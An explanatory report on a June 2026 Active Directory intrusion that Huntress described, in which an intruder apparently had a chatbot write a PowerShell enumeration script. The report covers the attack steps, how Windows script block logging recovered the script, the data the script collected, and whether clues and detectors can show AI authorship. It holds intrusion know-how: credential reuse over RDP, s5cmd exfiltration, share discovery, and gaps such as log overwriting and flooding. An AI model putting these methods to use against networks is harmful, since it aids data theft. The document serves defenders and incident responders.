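# Huntress's July 2026 report of AI-generated malware in an Active Directory intrusion

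## What happened in the intrusion of 3 June 2026

On 3 June 2026 an intruder logged in to an organisation's Windows server and within minutes ran a script that listed the organisation's users, computers and groups. The security company Huntress recovered the script from Windows logs and concluded that an AI had written it. In Huntress's view, the intruder told a language model (an AI that writes text and code in reply to a prompt) what the script should do, then kept pasting errors back until the script worked. Huntress published the case on 8 July 2026, and within days the security press reported it as AI-generated malware used in a real attack.

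The public record of the intrusion is based on one blog post, Huntress's *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the analysts Jevon Ang and Dray Agha. Most of the post is about the script. It describes the break-in in five bullet points, which the news articles rely on.

### Active Directory, and why intruders read it early

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users, computers, groups and permissions, and organisations use it to control who can log in to what. According to Microsoft, it stores information about user accounts, such as names, passwords and phone numbers, and about shared resources such as servers and printers. It lets an office worker type one password and then use a file server, a printer and the email system without a separate account for each.

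The server that holds this database and handles queries and logins is a domain controller. TechTarget's *What is Active Directory (AD)?* describes it as a machine running Windows Server with the directory service installed. A "domain" is the set of accounts and machines that one such directory covers. Large organisations run several domain controllers. Each holds a complete copy of its domain's directory, according to Microsoft, so someone who wants to read the directory needs to find only one.

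Reading Active Directory takes no special privileges, so an ordinary employee's password can be enough to start looking for weaknesses. In September 2024, the American civilian cyber agency CISA (2024) announced joint guidance from six government cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, with the Australian Signals Directorate as lead author. The agencies write that every user in Active Directory has enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses in it. They also write that the relationships between accounts, groups and machines are so tangled that organisations often overlook the dangerous ones.

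Enumeration means systematically listing a network's users, computers, groups or shared folders. Intruders do it early because, with only a stolen password, they do not know which accounts belong to administrators or which machines hold anything worth taking. According to the six agencies, intruders commonly enumerate Active Directory after they first get in, and sometimes end up understanding it better than its owners do. They then use that knowledge to gain higher privileges, move to other machines and, at worst, take control of the whole domain. Control of the domain gives them access to every system and user that the directory manages. The agencies warn that removing a determined intruder at that point can require resetting every password or rebuilding the directory.

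Administrators also list the directory routinely for legitimate reasons, and the agencies recommend that they do it more often. The agencies suggest that defenders use tools such as BloodHound, which draws the relationships in a directory as a graph. Ang and Agha also name BloodHound among the offensive tools that defenders have spent years learning to recognise.

### The other terms in the case

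Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is Microsoft's system for viewing and controlling a Windows computer from another location. A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection that gives people outside the office access to the internal network, and many organisations require staff to connect through one before they can use RDP. Where these systems require only a password, anyone who has stolen one can log in.

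PowerShell is the scripting language built into Windows, which is partly why intruders like it. A PowerShell script is a text file of instructions that the computer carries out in order. Administrators write them daily to create accounts, check machines and produce inventories.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language and repeating until the result works. Ang and Agha define it similarly, contrasting it with typing the syntax by hand. Many people vibe code with no criminal purpose.

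### Who Huntress is

Huntress is a security company that monitors other organisations' computers. Analysts in its round-the-clock security operations centre review alerts from customers' machines and investigate the ones that seem serious. Judging by the product news in its July 2026 threat review (Huntress, 2026), the company also sells endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software that records and checks activity on each computer, and a SIEM, which collects logs from many machines, makes them searchable and raises alerts. Its other products include protection for Microsoft accounts and security training for staff.

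Ang and Agha had first-hand records of the case, since the script came from Huntress's own SIEM. Huntress also has a commercial interest in the story. Ang and Agha end the post by urging defenders to stop relying rigidly on signatures (fixed patterns, such as a file's hash, that security software uses to recognise known malware) and to use behavioural analytics instead, for which they recommend the Huntress SIEM. This interest gives little reason to doubt the sequence of events, which consists of logins and named files of the kind that logs record, but more reason to doubt the post's general claims about how AI is changing crime.

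### The intrusion, step by step

The intruder first opened an RDP session on a Windows server using already compromised credentials. The server was domain-joined, meaning it belonged to the organisation's Active Directory and accepted logins from it. A person logged in to such a machine with a directory account can query a domain controller straight away. Ang and Agha say only that context suggested the intruder entered through the VPN. They put this in brackets and cite no VPN log, so it is best read as an informed guess.

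Criminals can have a working password of this kind well before they use it to break in. The July review describes one way this can happen, in a separate campaign where attackers tried stolen logins on SonicWall firewall and VPN portals at dozens of unrelated organisations. Huntress confirmed about 30 compromises and saw the attackers checking at scale which logins worked, without then doing anything by hand. Huntress draws no connection between that campaign and the June intrusion.

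Once on the server, the intruder worked through interactive command prompts and put tools in C:\ProgramData, a standard Windows folder where programs keep data that all users of the machine share. Ang and Agha describe the folder as a "nefariously common" place for this step, which is known as staging. They describe somebody typing commands in a live session, and they report the use of AI only in making one script.

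The intruder started with that script, saving it to the staging folder as Untitled1.ps1 and running it within minutes of the login. The script found a domain controller, exported lists of the directory's contents, and packed them into an archive with a summary page.

Roughly half an hour later the intruder deployed s5cmd, a free command-line program for moving files to and from Amazon's S3 cloud storage and compatible services. Companies use programs like it for backups and bulk transfers. It appeals to thieves because it is fast and is not malware. An intruder can use it to copy a victim's files directly into rented storage.

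Huntress had already seen intruders use s5cmd to steal data. Its earlier post *Exposing Data Exfil* describes a Qilin ransomware attack in which the intruders got in through an exposed RDP service, copied documents out with s5cmd, and then pushed the ransomware to other machines. Huntress had seen a nearly identical use of the tool in another incident five weeks earlier. A later post, *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed*, covers ransomware cases from February 2026 and also lists s5cmd among the legitimate utilities Huntress has seen used in data theft. The tool's appearance on a server half an hour after a suspicious login is therefore a strong sign of exfiltration, the copying of data out of the victim's network.

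The last tool was SharpShares, which lists the shared folders that a user can open across a domain but does not copy anything. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, carries the project's own description of this function and dates the code to September 2020. The intruder excluded the common administrative shares, which Windows creates for system management, so that the tool would show the folders where staff keep their files. Ang and Agha interpret this as a search for more data to steal.

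That is the most likely purpose, given the order of events, but lists of shares have other uses. The DFIR Report, which publishes accounts of real intrusions, identifies both data theft and choosing targets for ransomware encryption as uses in *ShareFinder* (2023), its study of a similar tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have seen intruders scan shared folders for passwords left in files. Ang and Agha's timeline ends with the list, and they do not say what the intruder did with it or whether a second round of copying followed.

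Huntress also writes that AI "isn't changing the game by any means during this incident", a remark that much of the coverage repeated. It says the attack followed the same smash-and-grab pattern that defenders had seen for years, now "selectively augmented by AI". It then adds that this mixture favours speed over stealth and lets attackers do serious damage faster than ever.

### Whether data left the network

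In the bullet point on s5cmd, Ang and Agha say that the intruder deployed the program and that criminals often abuse it, but they don't say that any files left the network. They come closest to reporting a theft in the next bullet point, which begins "After securing the initial payload from the compromised server". "Payload" usually means the code that an attacker brings in, and Ang and Agha use it in that sense for the script two bullet points earlier. Here the payload was secured from the server, so the only sensible reading is that it means stolen data.

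In its July review, Huntress summarizes the case as "an RDP pivot, noisy AD enum, and fast exfil", so the company believes that data was stolen. Huntress doesn't say in either text what the data was, how much there was, or whether the archive of directory lists was taken.

### What Huntress has not made public

Huntress has not disclosed the victim's name, sector, country or size. Readers therefore cannot tell how many accounts the directory held, which greatly affects how useful a map of it was.

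Huntress does not attribute the intrusion to any group or say whether it saw the same attacker elsewhere. The resemblance to the Qilin case does not help identify the attacker, because anyone can download s5cmd and RDP is among the most common ways to gain access.

The public also does not know which AI model wrote the script, through which product, or in response to what prompts. Huntress probably does not know either, because it worked from the text that Windows logged when the script ran on the victim's server, and any conversation that produced that text took place on the attacker's side. Ang and Agha describe a back-and-forth with a chatbot, but they are inferring it from the finished script.

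The post also does not report how the credentials were compromised, whether the account had administrator rights or a second login factor, or whether the intruder used the lists that the script produced. SharpShares, for example, does not need those lists, because it finds shares across a domain without Untitled1.ps1.

The largest gap concerns the defence. Ang and Agha do not say which alert opened the case, or whether Huntress noticed the intruder during the session or pieced the events together afterwards. They also do not say how the intrusion ended. Huntress may have cut the server off, or the intruder may have finished and left. The post mentions no ransomware or ransom demand. In its general statistics, Huntress has reported that in more than 70 percent of ransomware attacks, the attackers copied data out immediately before encrypting. That figure does not give the share of thefts that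 end in ransomware, so it does not establish what happened after SharpShares ran.

Huntress must have left out some of these details out of ordinary discretion about a customer, and it may not have known others. In one of the February 2026 cases, an attack with the INC ransomware, Huntress said it could not determine how the attacker had got in, because its software was missing from part of the customer's network and the customer had not bought the SIEM. In the June case, it clearly had SIEM records from the server where the script ran. It does not say how much of the rest of the network it could see, so an outsider cannot tell which details Huntress withheld and which it never knew.

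### Errors in the coverage

Several news reports differ from the post in ways that matter to anyone using them to prepare for a similar attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* says that s5cmd and SharpShares together "handled data exfiltration", but only s5cmd can do that. A defender who finds SharpShares on a server has found somebody who is still looking for files, and may have time to stop the copying. The magazine's version would suggest that the files had already gone. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), a brief drawn from the Infosecurity article, leaves out SharpShares but still attributes the exfiltration to "legitimate cloud tools", in the plural, though Ang and Agha mention only one. IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026),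 published the same day as the post, describes both programs correctly.

Ang and Agha give up on signatures and tell defenders to concentrate on behaviour, because AI can change the syntax of a script but cannot easily change what listing a directory involves. TechRadar muddled this advice in the summary line published with Fadilpašić's *Vibe coded threats shift again* (2026), where it asks how to spot an attack "when signatures and behaviors can no longer be used".

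Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, adds that the Huntress SIEM detected the activity through behavioural telemetry, and IT Security Guru reports much the same. Huntress's post includes a screenshot with a caption about the SIEM "identifying the tradecraft deployed", but it doesn't say when this happened, and analysts could have produced the same screenshot by searching the logs afterwards. Paganini also dates the investigation itself to 3 June, whereas Ang and Agha give that date for the incident.

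*Artificial Intelligence in the Hands of Cybercriminals*, by Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team (UZCERT), treats s5cmd as preparation and data theft as a likely next stage. This is more cautious than Huntress's description, "fast exfil".

Infosecurity Magazine prints the post's best-known quotation as "AI isn't changing the game", without the words that limit it to this incident. Ang and Agha open the same post by saying that AI-augmented tradecraft "is changing the threat landscape".

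## Recovering the script from Windows logs, and what it did

Ang and Agha rebuilt the full text of Untitled1.ps1 from a Windows event log that the Huntress SIEM had collected. Huntress does not say whether the script file was still on the server. It then published the whole script for other defenders to study, as IT Security Guru reported. Without that log, an investigator might have had only the record that Windows can make when a program starts, which would show PowerShell opening Untitled1.ps1 but not what the file contained.

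### What script block logging records

The text came from script block logging, a Windows setting that records PowerShell code as it runs. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015), which introduced the feature alongside PowerShell 5, defines a script block as the basic unit of executable code. A block can be one typed command, a function or an entire script. PowerShell writes the text of each block to its operational log as event 4104, even when another program is running the PowerShell engine in the background.

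PowerShell writes the record before it runs the code, so deleting the script file afterwards does not remove the text from the log. Because of this timing, the record contains every line of the block, including lines that PowerShell never reached, but none of the results. Event 4104 can show that Untitled1.ps1 had instructions for listing the organisation's users, but investigators need other evidence, such as the files the script produced, to determine whether the list was complete. Perez (2026), in *Building a Detection Foundation*, recommends also turning on transcription, a separate setting that saves what a user typed and what appeared on the screen.

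By default, PowerShell logs a block only the first time it is used, so the number of records does not reliably show how often a script ran. Administrators can also log the start and end of every run, though Microsoft warns that this can produce an extremely large number of events.

Perez describes how to trace a script to the person who ran it, since the script's text does not identify them. The investigator takes the time and account from the 4104 record, finds the matching record of PowerShell starting, and uses the login identifier in that record to find the login and the address it came from. In the June case, that address could help determine whether the intruder came in through the VPN.

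### Putting a long script back together

A long script does not fit into a single event, so PowerShell splits it across several. According to Detection Wiki's *Event ID 4104*, each event contains the part number, the total number of parts, the text, an identifier for the block, and the path of the script file. To rebuild a script, an investigator collects all the events with the same identifier, sorts them by part number and joins the text. If there are fewer events than the stated total, some of the script is missing. The path shows which file the code came from, and Huntress probably used it to link the text to the file in C:\ProgramData.

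Routine log rotation can remove parts of a script. Singh's *Reconstructing PowerShell scripts from multiple Windows event logs* gives an example in which rotation had removed dozens of parts and left only 97 to 121. Singh notes that even a fragment can help an investigation, but rotation removes the oldest records first, so a script tends to lose its opening. The opening of Untitled1.ps1, which searches for a domain controller, contains what Huntress considers its most glaring evidence of AI authorship. With a smaller log, Huntress might have recovered only the directory lists and the archive step, and had much less evidence of who or what wrote the script.

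Huntress says it "fully recreated" the script, but does not say how many parts it joined. It also ran the result in a lab, which is some evidence that the reconstruction is sound, because a script missing a large piece would probably have failed.

### Whether obfuscation defeats the log

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, states that script block logging captures a script's content no matter how its author obfuscated it. Obfuscating code means rewriting it so that people and security software struggle to read it.

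Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) largely supports the statement, because both the obfuscated and the deobfuscated blocks end up in the log. In Microsoft's worked example from the same month, a short script decodes a hidden line and runs it, which leaves four records: the decoding function, the encoded text, the instruction to run the result, and finally the hidden line in plain form.

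Perez adds that PowerShell records each block exactly as it receives it, without decoding it, which the Alliance's wording leaves out. If a script is obfuscated, readable code appears in the log only where the script itself decodes something and passes it back to PowerShell as a new block. The Alliance is right that obfuscation does not keep a script out of the log, but an investigator may still have to work out what the recorded text means. Huntress did not have this problem with Untitled1.ps1, whose functions were not hidden.

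### When the log lets an investigator down

Published advice conflicts on whether script block logging is on by default. Singh writes that it has been since PowerShell 5.0 came out in 2015. Microsoft's *about_Logging*, the documentation for the PowerShell built into Windows, explains how to enable it and says that new sessions will then log their code, so enabling it after a break-in will not recover what the intruder has already run. EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025*, a page of security checks, lists a missing setting as a fault to correct, which suggests that full logging is not on by default.

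The confusion probably comes from a fallback that Microsoft built into PowerShell. Microsoft wrote in 2015 that most companies realise they need the logging only after it is too late. PowerShell therefore logs some blocks even when logging isn't configured, if they contain terms that malicious scripts often use. Microsoft calls this "a record of last resort", and it is no substitute for the full setting. *List of suspicious strings used by PowerShell `SuspiciousContentChecker` function*, by the GitHub user nasbench, reproduces the terms that trigger the fallback, some of which are common in ordinary administrative scripts. A script that lists a directory may therefore leave a record on a server where nobody turned logging on. Setting the policy to "Disabled", instead of leaving it unset, turns off the fallback too.

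Huntress does not say who enabled the logging in the June case, or whether the fallback caught the script. A security product may have enabled the logging. One Trend Micro product, for example, turns on script block logging when installed on certain older versions of Windows.

The setting helps only if the records survive until someone looks at them. By default, new events overwrite old ones when a Windows log is full, as Microsoft's *Policy CSP* describes for the application log. Perez considers the default size of the PowerShell log often too small and suggests raising it to about 500 megabytes. Legitimate software also runs a lot of PowerShell, so normal activity on a busy server can overwrite an intruder's records. An intruder can also flood the log on purpose, so Microsoft advises sending events to another machine as soon as possible. Huntress was working from records in its SIEM, so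 it did not have to depend on what was left on a server that the intruder had controlled.

An investigator can also search the wrong log. PowerShell 7, which organisations install separately, writes its 4104 events to its own log. According to Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows*, it needs its own logging setting, and somebody must register it with Windows before it can write any events. The log that Ang and Agha name belongs to the older, built-in version of PowerShell, so the intruder used that version.

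Script block logging can also expose passwords, because it records any that a script contains. An intruder who can read the log may find new credentials there. Microsoft recommends encrypting the sensitive content and keeping the decryption key on a different machine. An investigator then needs that key to read the encrypted content.

### Finding a domain controller

The script first had to find a server to question. It had five ways of doing so and was built to try them in turn:

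1. DNS, the system that matches names to network addresses.
2. nltest, a Windows command-line program for checking connections to a domain.
3. Microsoft's Active Directory module for PowerShell.
4. Environment variables, which are values that Windows keeps available to running programs.
5. A server name written into the script itself.

Ang and Agha call this over-engineered. The script was running on a machine that already belonged to the domain, so one of the earlier methods should have worked. The name in the last step was an example that nobody had replaced with a real one. Paganini observes that this name would have mattered only if the other four methods had all failed, so the script probably never used it. The name still appears in the logs because event 4104 records unused lines along with the rest.

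### What the script collected

Once it had a domain controller, the script requested one kind of information after another and saved most of the results as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. It wrapped the requests in "try/catch" blocks, a standard way to handle errors, so that if one request failed, the script could still go on to the next.

Huntress published the names of the output files. The right-hand column below explains how each kind of data is generally useful to an intruder. How much this intruder gained from any of it is unknown.

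| File | What it lists | What an intruder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| AD_Users.csv | User accounts | Which login names exist, and often whose they are |
| AD_Simple_Users.csv | User accounts, by its name in a simpler form | The same, in a list that is quicker to read |
| AD_Users_With_Email.csv | Users who have an email address | Whom to send deceptive messages |
| AD_Computers.csv | Computers in the domain | Which machines exist, and from their names perhaps which hold files or backups |
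| AD_Groups.csv | Groups | Which groups give their members power over other systems |
| AD_OUs.csv | Organisational units, the folders into which administrators sort accounts and machines | How the organisation divides itself, for example by department or office |
| AD_Subnets.csv and DNS_Subnets.txt | Subnets, the ranges of addresses on the network | Which other parts of the network there are to explore |
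| AD_Trusts.csv | Trusts, under which one domain accepts logins from another | Which other domains may be within reach |

Some Active Directory groups have more power than their names suggest. *Active Directory Security Tip #6*, from a blog on securing the directory, explains that members of Print Operators can log on to domain controllers and install drivers there, which makes the group highly privileged. Server Operators are in effect local administrators of the domain controllers. A forgotten account in either group is a much easier target for an intruder than a well-guarded administrator account. The blog recommends keeping Print Operators empty and using Server Operators sparingly.

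An intruder can use trusts to move beyond the organisation where the intrusion began, since a trust can link a subsidiary or a recently acquired company to its parent. *BSides NoVa 2025 Presentation Slides Posted*, from the same blog, gives an example with two forests (a forest is one or more domains that share a single Active Directory installation). Accounts from one forest had rights in the other, so an attacker who took over the first would control the second as well. The list of trusts shows only that a link exists, so an intruder would still have to find an account with rights on the other side.

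The lists are more useful together. A user is of more interest to an attacker if the same name appears in a powerful group, as is a computer whose name suggests backups. Untitled1.ps1 left its operator to pick out these entries, whereas BloodHound can show a route from an ordinary account to an administrator's.

### The report, the archive and the traces

After saving the lists, the script wrote a summary page, AD_Report.html, which showed how successful the enumeration had been. Ang and Agha were puzzled that a thief would want a well-designed report and suspect that the AI added it unasked. The page has some use to a person in a hurry, since it shows at a glance which lists the script had retrieved. The script then compressed the whole folder into a zip archive, which is quicker to copy out of a network than ten loose files. Ang and Agha describe this last phase as preparation for exfiltration.

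The script saved its output in a folder named C:\AD_Reports_ followed by the date and time, and gave the archive the same name with .zip at the end. The intruder kept the script and the other tools in C:\ProgramData, so an investigator who searched only there would find the script but miss everything it had collected. The date and time in the name give a starting point for a timeline. Several such folders would suggest that the script ran several times, which might not be clear from the 4104 records alone.

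Even if the intruder deleted the folder, the code in the log would show where to look for remnants. The folder and the archive would not prove theft. An investigator would need evidence of the copying itself, such as records of s5cmd running or of a large transfer to cloud storage.

Huntress calls the script "highly aggressive, noisy". In security work, a noisy tool produces a lot of activity for defenders to notice. Ang and Agha do not explain the phrase, but their description of the script supports it. The script queried whole categories of directory data in quick succession, whereas a cautious intruder might have looked up a few accounts. It left its code in plain text and wrote a set of clearly labelled files to the disk. It also printed coloured progress messages, but only the operator would have seen those, unless transcription was on and saved a copy.

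Huntress published a screenshot of the script running in a lab and an example of the report it produced. These confirm that the code works and show what its operator would have seen. Huntress gives no measurements from the lab, such as the number of queries the script sent or the time it took. The lab run also cannot show what the script found at the victim's organisation or whether every step succeeded there.

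### Whether the script is malware

Untitled1.ps1 reads information and packages it in an archive. It does not break into anything, raise its user's privileges, spread to other machines, encrypt files or send the archive anywhere. Without the script, the intruder would still have broken in and probably stolen data, but would have known less about the network.

Administrators want very similar scripts. In November 2025, ajitsgovilkar (2025) posted *Need Powershell Script for consolidated report of Active Directory users* on a Microsoft forum, asking for a report of all live accounts and those unused for 90 days. A reply a week later described the need as a single script covering all the user and computer reports, to avoid running several commands. Security specialists also publish scripts that read the directory. The blog that warns about Print Operators offers one that looks for members of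 privileged groups, so that defenders can remove those who should not be there.

News reports nonetheless called the script malware. Infosecurity Magazine opened its article by describing a threat actor "caught using AI-generated malware". Ang and Agha are a little more careful, using "malware" for the wider trend of vibe-coded attack software and mostly calling Untitled1.ps1 itself a script, a payload or an enumeration tool.

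Calling the script "malware" is defensible if the word covers any software that somebody makes or brings along to attack a victim. The word fits badly if it means code that does damage when it runs, or code that an expert could recognise as hostile by reading it. The script is titled "AD Information Gathering Script", and an administrator could have run the same file for an audit without harming anyone. "Reconnaissance script" is more accurate, and it avoids the suggestion in some headlines that an AI had produced something destructive.

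The choice of word affects how an investigator treats a similar find. Known ransomware on a server is an emergency no matter who put it there, but a folder of directory reports might belong to the IT department. An investigator would first establish which account created the folder, from which machine, and whether the account's owner remembers creating it.

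## Judging whether an AI wrote the script

Ang and Agha had only the script as evidence, yet they call it "undeniably AI-generated". Under the heading "The smoking guns", they list the title, an unedited server name, the five ways of finding a domain controller and the coloured output. Elsewhere in the post, they also find the HTML report suspicious.

Authorship clues are features of code that investigators take as signs of who or what wrote it. A clue is useful here only if it appears more often in AI-written scripts than in human-written ones, so each clue has to be checked against code that people write.

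### The title

Huntress infers from the script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", that someone pasted errors back into a chat. This is plausible because chatbots often describe a corrected script in such terms after a user complains that the last one failed, and a person writing a tool for private use has little reason to state in the title that it works.

The title also fits a script that a person wrote for others to download. People who share scripts and cracked software often advertise them as "100% working", and "fixed" is a common label for a second upload after complaints about the first.

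Paganini goes further than Huntress and describes the title as the label an AI gives "the version that finally passed testing". But the title isn't evidence that the script was tested, because a chatbot that only writes text does not run its code and can write a claim of 100 percent success before anyone has tried it.

### The server name

The script's last fallback for finding a domain controller was a fixed name, which Paganini gives as Server1.HR.local. Huntress calls it "a literal LLM placeholder", meaning a name the model made up to complete the line.

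The name could also come from a test lab or a tutorial. "Server1" is an obvious name for the first machine in a practice network, and tutorial writers invent small companies with HR departments. Or it could be a real server on another network where somebody used the script earlier. The attacker might also have typed it into the prompt as an example, in which case an AI wrote the script but did not invent the name. Ang and Agha had access to the victim's network, which readers don't, so they presumably checked that it was not the victim's server.

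An investigator can test some of these explanations. If the name and the lines around it appear in a public script from before chatbots could write code, the case for AI authorship loses its best evidence. If the name matches a server in another intrusion, it is probably a leftover and may identify an earlier victim. Huntress does not report checking for either match. In all of these explanations, the operator ran code without adapting it to the target network, so the name is better evidence that the operator copied the code than that an AI wrote it.

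### Five ways to find a domain controller

Huntress argues that a human would pick the best one or two methods of finding the domain controller (DC), whereas a language model told to "make sure it doesn't fail to find the DC" would produce every method it had learned. Huntress wrote that prompt as an illustration, because nobody recovered a real one.

Sense of Security's *ADRecon*, a PowerShell tool for auditors, administrators and penetration testers, is a useful comparison because it collects much of the same information as the script and predates today's code-writing models. It uses Microsoft's administration tools if the computer has them, and otherwise queries the domain controller through LDAP, a standard protocol for reading directories. This fits Huntress's estimate of one or two methods, although these are ways of querying the server rather than finding it. An author who expected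 many unfamiliar networks would still have a reason to add more methods.

The five methods are evidence that an AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence than the claim that they "scream" AI suggests. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written code with the output of several language models. In every programming language it covered, the models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones and half the cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through the code). Excess is therefore not a general sign of AI code. However, the finding concerns single functions, and a script made of short, simple functions can still do one job five times.

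### The colours and the HTML report

Coloured output is almost no evidence that an AI wrote the script. Ang and Agha admit that they like pretty console output too, and administrators commonly print successes in green and failures in red to make a long run easier to follow.

The HTML report has precedent in older tools. Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, distributes ldapdomaindump, which reads Active Directory and writes the results as web pages by default. It also writes files for other programs to process. According to its description, directory data is often hard to read in its original form, and an intruder could want a report for that reason alone.

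ADRecon's output layout is even closer, and almost the same as that of Untitled1.ps1. ADRecon creates a folder whose name ends in the date and time, and fills it with CSV files and an Excel report with summary views. It can also produce HTML. A person could have imitated such a tool, and so could a model that had learned from its code, so the layout is weak evidence of which one wrote the script. Huntress says AD_Report.html shows how successful the enumeration was, whereas the older tools' reports present the directory data itself. This difference slightly favours Huntress's view that an AI wrote the script, because a page about the script's own success is less useful to a thief and more like something a chatbot would add unasked.

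Huntress has also been inconsistent about what AI code looks like. *Reflecting on AI in 2025*, its review of the year's attacks, lists odd comments, inconsistent variable names and copy-paste errors among the typical signs. The same review cites thorough comments, a consistent documentation style and a clean structure as signs of AI in a malicious browser extension. Each set of traits may fairly describe some AI code, but an investigator who accepts both untidiness and tidiness as signs of AI will conclude that humans wrote very few scripts.

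### The file name

Paganini also takes the file name Untitled1.ps1 as a sign that the intruder pasted the script from a chatbot and never renamed the file. Huntress does not use this clue.

The name Untitled1.ps1 almost certainly comes from a script editor. Windows includes one called the PowerShell Integrated Scripting Environment (ISE). Petri's *An Overview of the PowerShell ISE Object Model* shows a new, unsaved file in it named Untitled2.ps1, so an earlier file in the same session would probably be named Untitled1.ps1. Microsoft's *How to Write and Run Scripts in the Windows PowerShell ISE* confirms that new files are .ps1 scripts by default and that the user can rename them when saving. The ISE is still easy to find. Microsoft's *Configure the Windows PowerShell Integrated Scripting Environment (ISE)* describes it as a supported part of Windows that no longer receives new features.

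The name Untitled1.ps1 suggests that somebody opened a blank file, put the script in it and saved it without choosing a name. The text could have come from a chatbot, a forum, a colleague's message or the person's own typing. Administrators' computers must hold many files with this name that have nothing to do with AI.

An investigator can check the name against the server's records. If they show the ISE starting shortly before the script ran, the intruder probably pasted the text in during the session. Otherwise, he probably brought the finished file with him. The file's encoding, the way it stores characters as bytes, may also help. Microsoft states that the ISE saves new scripts in a particular form of Unicode by default, so a surviving copy in that form would suggest that the ISE created it. The text in the event log does not reveal the encoding, because PowerShell does not preserve the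 original file's bytes there.

### How far the clues add up

No single clue is enough to show whether an AI wrote the script, so the case for AI authorship depends on all the clues together. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to combine them.

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a script of this kind is as likely to come from an AI as from a person. The odds are 1 to 1. The investigator then gives each clue a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the clue appears in AI-written scripts than in human-written ones. The server name gets 5, the title 4, the five methods 2 and the HTML report 1.5. The colours get 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. If the clues are independent, the investigator can multiply the ratios:

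5 × 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 60

The odds are now 60 to 1 that an AI wrote the script, which is a probability of 60/61, or about 98 percent.

The clues are independent if, among human-written scripts, one clue does not make the others more likely, and the same holds among AI-written scripts. Their independence is doubtful. For example, someone writing a script without AI for strangers to download would not know their networks, so he might include an example server name and several ways of finding a domain controller. He would also want people to choose his script, so he might give it a boastful title and an attractive report. All four clues would then come from writing for strangers.

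Suppose one in ten human-written scripts is of this kind, and these scripts show all four clues as often as AI-written scripts do. Then human-written scripts overall show all four clues at least a tenth as often as AI-written ones, so the combined ratio cannot be higher than 10, even if multiplying the separate ratios gives a larger number. At a ratio of 10, the odds are 10 to 1 and the probability is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

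The judgment also depends on how likely the investigator thought AI authorship was before examining the script. Many people now routinely ask an AI for scripts, which is a reason to start above even odds. An investigator who knew that a particular gang reused old scripts would start lower.

| Starting probability that an AI wrote the script | After clues worth 60 together | After clues worth 10 together |
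|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 98% | 91% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 98% |

Most of these results would justify writing "probably" in an incident report, but not Huntress's "undeniably". Huntress is more cautious later in the post, where it says that the title "strongly implies" a conversation and that the HTML report is "likely" the model's addition. Ang and Agha list only features that point towards AI, and do not say whether they looked for any that point away from it.

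The Cloud Security Alliance more accurately calls the evidence "circumstantial but cumulative". It is circumstantial because nobody has a chat log showing that a model wrote the script, and cumulative because several weak clues together count for more than any one of them. The phrase omits only that the clues may overlap. In some other cases, the code itself contains better evidence. In an attack on a retailer, for example, the security company Symantec found code comments that appeared to record a model's reasoning.

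### Asking an AI, or using a detector

Software might give a more objective answer, and Huntress has tried it. Huntress wrote in its review of 2025 that "AI-verification tooling" flagged a script meant to steal backup passwords as machine-produced. A picture of the exchange has a caption about Huntress "asking AI if AI authored the script", an irony the company concedes. Huntress does not give the tool's error rate or mention a similar check on Untitled1.ps1.

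In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested this method by asking eight language models whether a human or an AI had written each solution to 18 programming exercises. Each exercise had one human solution and one from each of seven AI systems. The most accurate model, GPT-5-mini, was right 76 to 96 percent of the time, depending on which system wrote the AI code. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 71 percent of the time on code from ChatGPT but only 33 percent on code from CodeWhisperer, which is worse than random guessing.

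The wording of the question also changed the results. When Djire told the models to examine comments, names and keywords before answering, Claude Sonnet 5's score on the ChatGPT code rose to 94 percent, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 96 to 77 percent. An investigator who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a script cannot tell whether his wording has made the answer more or less reliable.

Purpose-built detectors did no better in that test. DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer classified almost every sample as AI-written, and scored 50 percent only because half the samples in each comparison were. Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as new models appear, but his test is poor evidence for that, because the AI code came from a dataset published in 2024 and included the output of quite old systems. The percentages are also rough, because the test had only 18 human solutions. The test does show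 that a detector can do respectably in its developers' own evaluation and still give an investigator no useful information about a new set of files.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale, with two million samples from 77 models. They trained detectors on some languages and kinds of program, then tested them on others. They used a score that penalizes both missed AI code and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 on familiar material, 0.42 when only the language was new, and 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. Over the whole test, every detector they trained did worse than random guessing.

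Their nine languages do not include PowerShell, and a script for mapping a directory is very different from the programming exercises those detectors were trained on. The only samples that every detector got wrong were human-written ones labelled as AI. When Orel and colleagues inspected these samples, they found no consistent signs of AI, such as wordy comments or unusual names. The detectors had apparently mislabelled them because the training examples did not cover that way of writing code.

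Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report better results in *From Tokens to Files*. They further trained one version of a small language model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. The detector goes through a file piece by piece and compares how well the two versions predict what comes next. When they set the threshold to raise false alarms on about 1 percent of human-written files, the detector caught about 48 percent of files in which an AI had written some or all of the code. On 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when few programmers had AI assistants, it raised false alarms on between 0.55 and 0.81 percent.

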